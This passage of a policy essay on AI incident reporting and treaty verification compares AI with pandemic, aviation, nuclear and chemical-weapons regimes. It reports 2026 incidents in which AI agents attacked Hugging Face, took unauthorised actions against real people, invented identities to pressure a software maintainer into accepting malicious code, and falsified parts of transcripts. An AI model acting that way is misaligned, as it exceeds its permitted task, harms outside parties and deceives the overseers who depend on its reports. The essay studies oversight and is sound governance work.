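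In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan quickly noticed the unusual pneumonia later named COVID-19, but the formal procedures for notification and declaring an emergency were "much too slow", according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). More than a week passed before China confirmed the cases to WHO on 3 January 2020. By then, a notice from Wuhan's health authorities had circulated in online chat groups, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* WHO's advisers were divided when they met on 22 January, and WHO declared an emergency eight days later.

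The panel also doubted that discouraging travel restrictions was realistic. Its co-chair, Helen Clark, argued that faster and wider restrictions would have seriously slowed the virus, according to The Irish Times' *WHO and global leaders could have averted Covid calamity, experts say*. If Clark is right, travel restrictions protect other countries but also discourage governments from warning them. A rule against travel bans cannot resolve this conflict, although compensating countries that report early might reduce it.

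Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, the date set in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The amendments add a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, and a committee to help states carry out the rules. Governments rejected a proposal for an earlier, lower-level alert and left the provisions on travel restrictions almost unchanged. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments.

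### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

No comparable international system exists for AI. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided whom to invite to investigate and what period they could study. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure and its plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the non-profit evaluator METR, first visited on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack wound down. They spent six days at OpenAI in total and published their findings on 26 August.

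OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. This was generous for a voluntary arrangement, but a crash investigator would not have needed the airline's permission. One reader who commented on the report wanted AI companies to offer the access that America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, or legislators to require it.

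The second incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing how well models could solve a hacking challenge. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

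AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the tests within an hour. Before publishing its account, the institute told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. It also contacted others who had been affected, and admitted that it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a test. In October, it published a further analysis of why the model attacked. The response was candid, but AISI was investigating its own failure, although it planned an outside review by METR. Governments would naturally turn to AISI to investigate other people's AI accidents, but aviation's rule on independence suggests they should give that job to a body that does not run such tests.

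### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have since given outside evaluators ongoing access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI reached agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

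An embedded evaluator can start work on the day of an accident and may notice warning signs beforehand, but its access comes from a contract with the company it may have to criticise. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls when writing their report. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have this worry.

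Such an investigator would also need considerable resources. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts. Aviation investigations divide the work in much the same way, with a preliminary report followed by a final one.

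### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and ten for a death. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report an accident in an internal test.

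California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

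California's definition is narrow, though. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July attack did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Lawyers could dispute at length whether that meets the definition.

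International arrangements are all voluntary. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. The framework helps governments compare reports but does not oblige anyone to submit one. The OECD also monitors news coverage, and its count of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Greater press interest probably explains part of that increase, and a count based on news cannot include accidents that companies keep secret. Signatories of the Paris Declaration in November 2026 promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline.

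### A definition, a scale and a deadline

Governments first need to agree on which losses of control a developer must report. A definition based on physical injury would leave out the July attack. One based on escape from a test environment would leave out AISI's incident, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. The health regulations offer a better method, in which officials answer a few questions that don't require them to understand the cause. A developer could ask whether the agents exceeded their permitted task, whether they reached anyone else's computers or accounts, whether they interfered with monitoring, and whether they continued after someone tried to stop them. If the answer to at least two of these questions was yes, the developer would have to file a report. This test would cover both incidents but not a chatbot's wrong answer.

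A severity scale would also work well for AI, especially if it counted failed safeguards, as the nuclear scale does. AISI's incident did no known harm, but in several cases only a vigilant human prevented harm. Someone other than the developer should assign the rating and revise it as evidence arrives. The levels would be less precise than for reactors, because investigators can measure a dose of radiation but cannot similarly measure how close an agent came to causing a disaster.

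AI incidents require shorter reporting deadlines than any of the older systems set. Most of the July attack took place within two days, so a report to California after 15 days would have helped only with learning lessons. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too long if it ran from the end of an assessment, as it does for diseases. The company should warn the victim directly as soon as it detects the intrusion and send the same message to its government. Passing the warning from the company to State A, then to an international body and then to State B would waste hours in which State B could still protect its servers.

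The aviation rules need one change to fit AI intrusions. The state where a crash happens leads the inquiry partly because the wreckage is there, but after an AI intrusion the developer holds most of the equivalent evidence. State A, the developer's state, should therefore lead, with a legal duty to give investigators access to the logs, the model and the staff. State B, where the intrusion happened, should have the full rights of a participant, not the limited rights of a state whose citizens died in a crash. Otherwise State A could protect its own company by controlling what State B sees.

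Governments could probably adopt a treaty limited to warnings quickly, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. The July attack has not affected public opinion as Chernobyl did, but the duties would be light. A right for foreign investigators to enter a frontier laboratory would be much harder to negotiate, because it would expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones.

### When investigators and prosecutors want the same evidence

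On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*. The state has good reason to sue, since a company that expects no penalty may take fewer precautions. But other developers will notice that OpenAI invited investigators, let them publish their findings and faced a lawsuit less than three months later. Their lawyers may well advise them to disclose less. Like South Africa after Omicron, a company may conclude that it would have been better off staying silent.

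Annex 13 addresses this problem by restricting what prosecutors and claimants can take from the safety inquiry. Witness statements, draft reports and cockpit voice recordings can be used for other purposes only if an authority, often a judge, decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. For use in a legal case, the record must also be necessary to settle an important disputed fact. The authority also considers any evidence of gross negligence. In the United States, lawyers can use the NTSB's factual reports about a crash in a claim for damages, but not its conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers can still face legal action. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing faced claims from victims' families and a criminal charge as well as safety investigations.

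Applied to AI, this approach would let California obtain OpenAI's logs and internal emails from the company itself, but normally not what an engineer told a safety investigator in confidence. The agents' written reasoning should not be protected like a cockpit recording. Pilots have privacy to lose and may speak less freely if they expect a court to hear them, whereas an AI agent has no legal interests of its own. A company's trade secrets may justify keeping parts of the reasoning from the public, but not from the court.

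California's reporting law keeps incident reports out of public records but, unlike Annex 13, does not restrict their use in court. Legislators could add such a restriction for statements made to an independent investigator, keep penalties for companies that fail to report, and reduce fines for those that report promptly. A developer would then risk more by hiding an accident than by disclosing it, and State B could still sue for its losses.

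## Inspection and verification

A duty to report accidents works only if the reports are true. A government that is proud of its AI industry may not look hard for errors in them, so other states will want to check for themselves. Verification means using inspections, measurements or records to check that a state is complying with a treaty. Governments have the most experience verifying treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where each side expected the other to cheat.

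### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Every other party must let the IAEA check that it does not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, begin with a declaration. The state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and sends it the design of each facility.

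Each facility's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. About once a year the operator measures the whole stock, and if it finds only 547 kg, somebody has to explain the missing 3 kg. The plutonium may have been stolen or may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be imprecise.

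Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that somebody opened a container, though the seal can't prevent it. During an inspection they compare the accounts with what is in the building, measure radiation and take samples for the agency's laboratory in Austria. Agency staff report their conclusions about each state every year to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

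The IAEA has defined how much missing nuclear material matters and how quickly inspectors should detect the loss. A "significant quantity" is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. This is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a loss within one month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, within three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to convert.

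These goals are hard to meet at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, inspectors cannot account for 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also have to watch the plant's pipes and doors.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that thousands of people had been working on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had never entered. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi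 guards fired into the air.

Safeguards had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct but did little to test whether it was complete. In response, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its enrichment research and the factories that make centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can normally demand access to further places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also swab surfaces for uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away. Accepting a protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have one in force.

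Wider powers help only if inspectors know where to look. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's inspections followed.

### Inspection in Iran

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave inspectors unusually close access. The United States left it in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran gradually exceeded the limits and, in February 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

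Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. For five months the agency had been unable to verify about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, material it aims to check every month. That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Iran agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges only at Natanz and Fordow, which made them easier to inspect but also easier to bomb. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this vulnerability as an advantage. It would have states gather their AI chips in declared data centres, partly so that other parties could destroy the chips if a state persisted in breaking the treaty. But a government that expects its declaration to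 be used as a list of targets has a strong reason to leave things out.

### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons whose ingredients have many peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched its members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, usually with a few days' notice or less, to check that companies are making what they say they make. Companies may cover equipment and papers irrelevant to the inspection to protect their trade secrets.

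Any OPCW member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested one in almost 30 years. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017, and six months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia but did not ask to inspect Russian laboratories.

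AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, observes that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful protector. It proposes that, under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. This is sensible if the threshold is hard to manipulate, since false alarms would soon make the inspectors unwelcome.

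The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Members send annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and the convention's support unit began in 2006 with three full-time staff. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973. According to Wasil and colleagues, it employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some germs for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. The West learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

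Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. It argued that countries violating the treaty could still hide their work in undeclared facilities, and it worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

### Lessons from five agreements

Wasil and colleagues compared these three systems with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear missiles and with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on arms exports. They conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, a balance between openness and secrecy, enough experts to follow the technology, and some benefit for joining, such as the IAEA's help with nuclear energy. They would consider giving extra weight to the leading AI powers while still representing every region.

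Inspectors make a weapons treaty more effective, but comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions may confuse cause and effect. The chemical convention has inspectors, and the biological one does not, partly because chemical weapons are easier to inspect. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs many tonnes, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from one small vial. American chemical companies also helped to design the chemical inspections, while drug companies lobbied against a protocol that would have added inspections to the biological convention. Whether an AI treaty can have effective inspectors depends on whether there is something large to count and whether AI developers help.

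### What inspectors could count in AI

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Inspectors could therefore count the chips and data centres, and measure the computation used in a training run. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do almost a thousand trillion per second.

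The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. Its *Summary* (2026) describes three verification tasks. Inspectors would find the chips, check that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certify tests of what finished models can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the search for chips into three parts. States would declare most of their existing chips, new chips would go from the factory to monitored sites, and a separate effort would look for hidden ones. The same distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one mattered in Iraq.

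Inspectors can confirm where a declared chip is without visiting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up. Governments could test this method on export controls before relying on it for a treaty.

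### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to rule out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about four times the limit.

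Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The annotated draft treaty would also require states to register their larger groups of chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that other proposals set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Their own proposal would require strict oversight above a threshold, with audits by a network of government AI safety institutes that could pause a project.

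The IAEA based its detection times on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into a bomb. The table applies the same calculation to Scher and colleagues' limit, assuming that a cheater links hidden H100 chips and runs them at half their top speed.

| Hidden chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 4 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 8 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 23 days |
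| 10,000 | $310 million | 2 days |

The limit of 16 unmonitored chips therefore looks safe. But a company that hid 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run long before the next 90-day update of the register. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips within about three weeks, which is faster than the IAEA's goal for plutonium. They would have some help, because 1,000 chips use as much electricity as several hundred homes and are hard to buy unnoticed.

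### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the code and data. An inspector could then pick two snapshots, repeat the training from the first and check whether the result matched the second. This resembles nuclear accounting, except that inspectors would look for unexplained chip time instead of missing plutonium.

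*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. According to the paper, verifying only total training computation, or the share of computing used for training, is unlikely to be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further, describing inspectors who review training code for banned methods and software that scans users' prompts and the models' answers for forbidden research. Users could disguise their work, and honest customers might object to the surveillance.

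*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some limits into the chips, so that a large cluster could shut down when it passed a ceiling. The paper acknowledges that such hardware is not ready.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its chip time by type of work. In their example of an agreed slowdown, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They think a basic log would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with 500,000 H100 chips, 6 per cent is 30,000 chips, enough to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The method is therefore much better suited to a general slowdown, where a small error matters little, than to a ban set at a fixed compute threshold.

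How much error to accept in verification is a political choice. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, that neither number came from a seismologist. The talks on a complete ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against planning for the worst case and wants experts to prepare the technical work even while a deal looks unlikely.

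Some of this preparation has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together American, Chinese and European researchers to discuss how to turn safety goals into claims that another country can check. They rely on human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring, which they say vary in maturity.

### Copied weights, cheaper training and secrets

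Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied, and even those of a very large model fit on a few hard drives. Once someone has copied them, counting chips will not recover the copies. The annotated draft reflects this in its treatment of models whose developers have already published the weights. It would let people keep using them and ban only large amounts of further training, above 10²³ FLOP. An AI treaty would thus resemble nuclear safeguards while a model is in training, and the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

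A limit on training computation also becomes less effective as training methods improve, whereas a given amount of plutonium does not become more explosive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If this continued, after two years a training run at the limit would reach a level of performance that had previously required eight times as much computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and let the new institution change the thresholds. A ban on research is far harder to verify than a limit on chips, because the work may require only a few people with laptops. Inspectors could interview scientists and protect whistleblowers, who mattered more than inspectors in exposing Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons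 programme.

Inspection could also spread what it is meant to control. An inspector who memorises a chemical plant's layout learns something useful, but one who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that a state can let others count its explosives without losing any, whereas cyber weapons are of little use once an opponent has seen them. The annotated draft would give its agency all the code for monitored training runs, and copies of the models on request. Leading developers would strongly resist this. They would expose much less if part of a training run were repeated in their own buildings, on machines that inspectors trust but cannot take away.

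### The case against a nuclear model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers (2025), argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. It makes the familiar point that AI has far more uses, and adds that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time make equally good ones. AI also becomes more valuable by degrees, so there is no obvious threshold to enforce like the one between having a nuclear weapon and not having one. The commentary prefers standards bodies such as ICAO, and sees the IAEA as part of an export cartel that works only while its members control something others need.

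Some of these points are weaker than they look. The chemical convention covers substances with thousands of ordinary uses, and arms treaties have often limited quantities where no natural line existed. Smuggling is also weak evidence about a treaty under which China would have agreed to register its chips. The argument about supply is harder to answer, because counting chips works only while so few companies can make them. If that changes, inspectors will have many more factories to watch. A later AI Frontiers commentary, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology.

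In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI arms control deal. They point out that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power.

### Would major powers give up an advantage?

Emery-Xu and colleagues searched the history of arms control and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing a powerful weapon without having a substitute. The apparent exceptions are weak. The powers could renounce germ weapons because they had nuclear ones and an epidemic might spread to their own side. In 1967 they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, where they saw little use for them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences that barely worked, and the United States withdrew from the agreement once such defences looked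 promising. The five nuclear powers also exempted themselves from the inspections that other states must accept.

The START treaties are the best evidence that great powers can accept intrusive inspection. They let American and Russian inspectors into each other's missile bases and, at first, let them keep watch around the clock outside certain missile factories. But both countries had far more warheads than they needed, and the system did not survive their dispute over Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last treaty expired in February 2026.

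In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on development and deployment can be verified and independently audited. The case for restraint would be most convincing for systems that their own makers might not be able to control, since such a system, like an epidemic, could harm the state that released it. Scher and colleagues' draft would let states keep the AI they already have, which is a substitute of a kind for the systems they would give up.

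Still, judging by the historical record, an early cap on all frontier training is unlikely. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible, though they consider a non-proliferation treaty easier to achieve because it would let the leading powers keep the technology and restrict everyone else. Such a treaty would not address accidents in the leading powers' own laboratories.

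### Inspecting State A's test site

A limit on training would not have helped State B, because the company in State A was testing agents that ran on existing models, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Inspectors could have verified every chip and training run and still missed the danger.

State A could instead promise that companies will test agents with strong hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. This would be much easier to verify. An inspector could check the cables, seal unused network ports and compare the site's records of outgoing traffic with its internet provider's, all without seeing the model. Inspections would have to come at short notice and include neighbouring buildings, unlike those in Iraq before 1991.

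A company could still run a secret test elsewhere, but it would gain little, whereas a state that secretly trains a stronger model might gain a great deal. Governments would also have to accept the rule for their own laboratories. The July test at Britain's AI Security Institute would have broken it because the agents had internet access.

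## Changing the rules as the technology changes

A treaty rule that requires companies to seal the network ports at a test site stops working once AI agents find another way out, even if inspectors still certify that every site complies. The parties would then have to amend the treaty, which can take longer than negotiating it did. Governments have faced this problem when regulating ships, aircraft, ozone-destroying chemicals and nerve agents, and in each field they found a faster way to change at least some of the rules.

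### Why ordinary amendments are slow

An amendment, like the treaty itself, normally binds only the states that ratify it. After delegates adopt the new text at a conference, each government gets its parliament's approval if the constitution requires that, adapts its own law and deposits a formal acceptance. The amendment takes effect once enough states, often two-thirds of them, have accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, this is usually more states than the treaty needed to enter into force, so a treaty gets harder to amend as it attracts members.

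Even routine amendments can take years to take effect. In October 2016, ICAO's members agreed to add four seats to the organisation's 36-member Council. The change needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026 (ICAO, 2026). IMO's members voted in November 1991 to write one of the organisation's committees into its founding treaty, and the amendment entered into force in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Busy parliaments have little reason to prioritise such administrative changes.

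### Shipping and tacit acceptance

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments adopted six amendments to its 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included all six. They also reversed the default for its technical rules through a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

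South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces the amendment procedure. Any party may propose a change, and IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties may take part, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change. It then counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year chosen by the committee, unless more than a third of the parties object, or a smaller group that owns half the world's merchant tonnage does. An accepted change takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected, though a party that needs more time can exempt itself for a year.

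If a party objects to an amendment, other parties no longer have to recognise that party's ship certificates on the point in dispute. The procedure does not apply to the convention's articles or first chapter, so changes to them still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

Governments used tacit acceptance for port security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A conference in London adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in December 2002, after just over a year of preparation, and the code took effect on 1 July 2004. This was close to the 18-month minimum under SOLAS, which consists of one year for objections plus six months. The code bound all 148 SOLAS parties at the time, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, and none had to ratify it.

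Most changes take effect more slowly because governments decided to introduce them together every four years, so that shipyards and owners would not have to keep adjusting. i-law lists four sets of SOLAS amendments, adopted between May 2016 and May 2018, that all took effect on 1 January 2020. The code for autonomous ships will also use tacit acceptance, but it won't be binding before 2032.

### Aviation and the right to differ

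The *Chicago Convention* leaves the details of air safety to annexes. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and typically takes about two years to adopt a proposal. A commission of technical experts reviews each proposal and consults governments. The Council, on which only some member states sit, then adopts the change by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states disapproves.

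A state can depart from an ICAO standard if it finds the standard impracticable or wants a different rule. It must notify ICAO, which tells the other members, so airlines can find out where a country's rules differ. If the standard has been amended, the state must give notice within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. But states don't have to recognise foreign pilots' licences and airworthiness certificates that fall below the minimum standards, so if a government sets its own standards too low, other countries may turn away its airlines.

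This arrangement makes standards easy to adopt but also easy to ignore. Some states neither comply nor report that they differ, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing national authorities to find out what they do in practice.

Equipment also takes time to install. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In late 2015, the Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018.

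### Ozone and votes that bind everyone

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to reduce the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They thought scientists might soon find the cuts too small, so they included two ways to change the rules.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol makes an earlier or deeper cut in a chemical that the protocol already controls. Any party can propose one six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot agree, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. A party that cannot accept this has to leave the protocol altogether, with a year's notice, and would then face limits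 on trade with the members. No party has ever left. The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes holdouts more flexible.

To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted both an adjustment and an amendment at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced the planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. It took effect in March 1991, eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which added other chemicals, among them the solvent carbon tetrachloride, took 25 months to take effect, in August 1992, and at first applied only to the few states that had ratified it.

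Three standing panels advise the parties on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They report at least every four years, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the parties can start discussing a change with evidence they all already have.

### Nerve agents after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in general and has an annex listing particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. When someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, the lists had not changed since 1997. The poison belonged to a family of Soviet nerve agents called Novichok, none of which was on the lists.

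Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party propose a technical change to the annexes. The head of the OPCW evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the next conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the OPCW notifies them, and none can opt out.

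*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how this worked in practice. Governments called for new listings as early as April 2018 but did not fully realise that one of them had to file a formal proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands filed one on 16 October, and the Council backed it 90 days later. The Council rejected a rival proposal from Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack. In April 2019 Russia objected to the Western proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. At the conference that November, the parties adopted the Western proposal and a modified version of the Russian one together, by consensus. Both took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

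If nobody had objected, the Western proposal would have taken effect around October 2019. Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months but did not stop it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports, every decision needs consensus, so a single objection can block a change. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's lists of controlled goods.

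About ten weeks after the new chemical list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it, though the agent's structure combined features of several listed chemicals. The attack was still illegal, because the convention's general ban does not depend on the lists. An AI treaty would need a similar general duty, since developers can change a model much faster than governments can describe it.

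### How long the changes took

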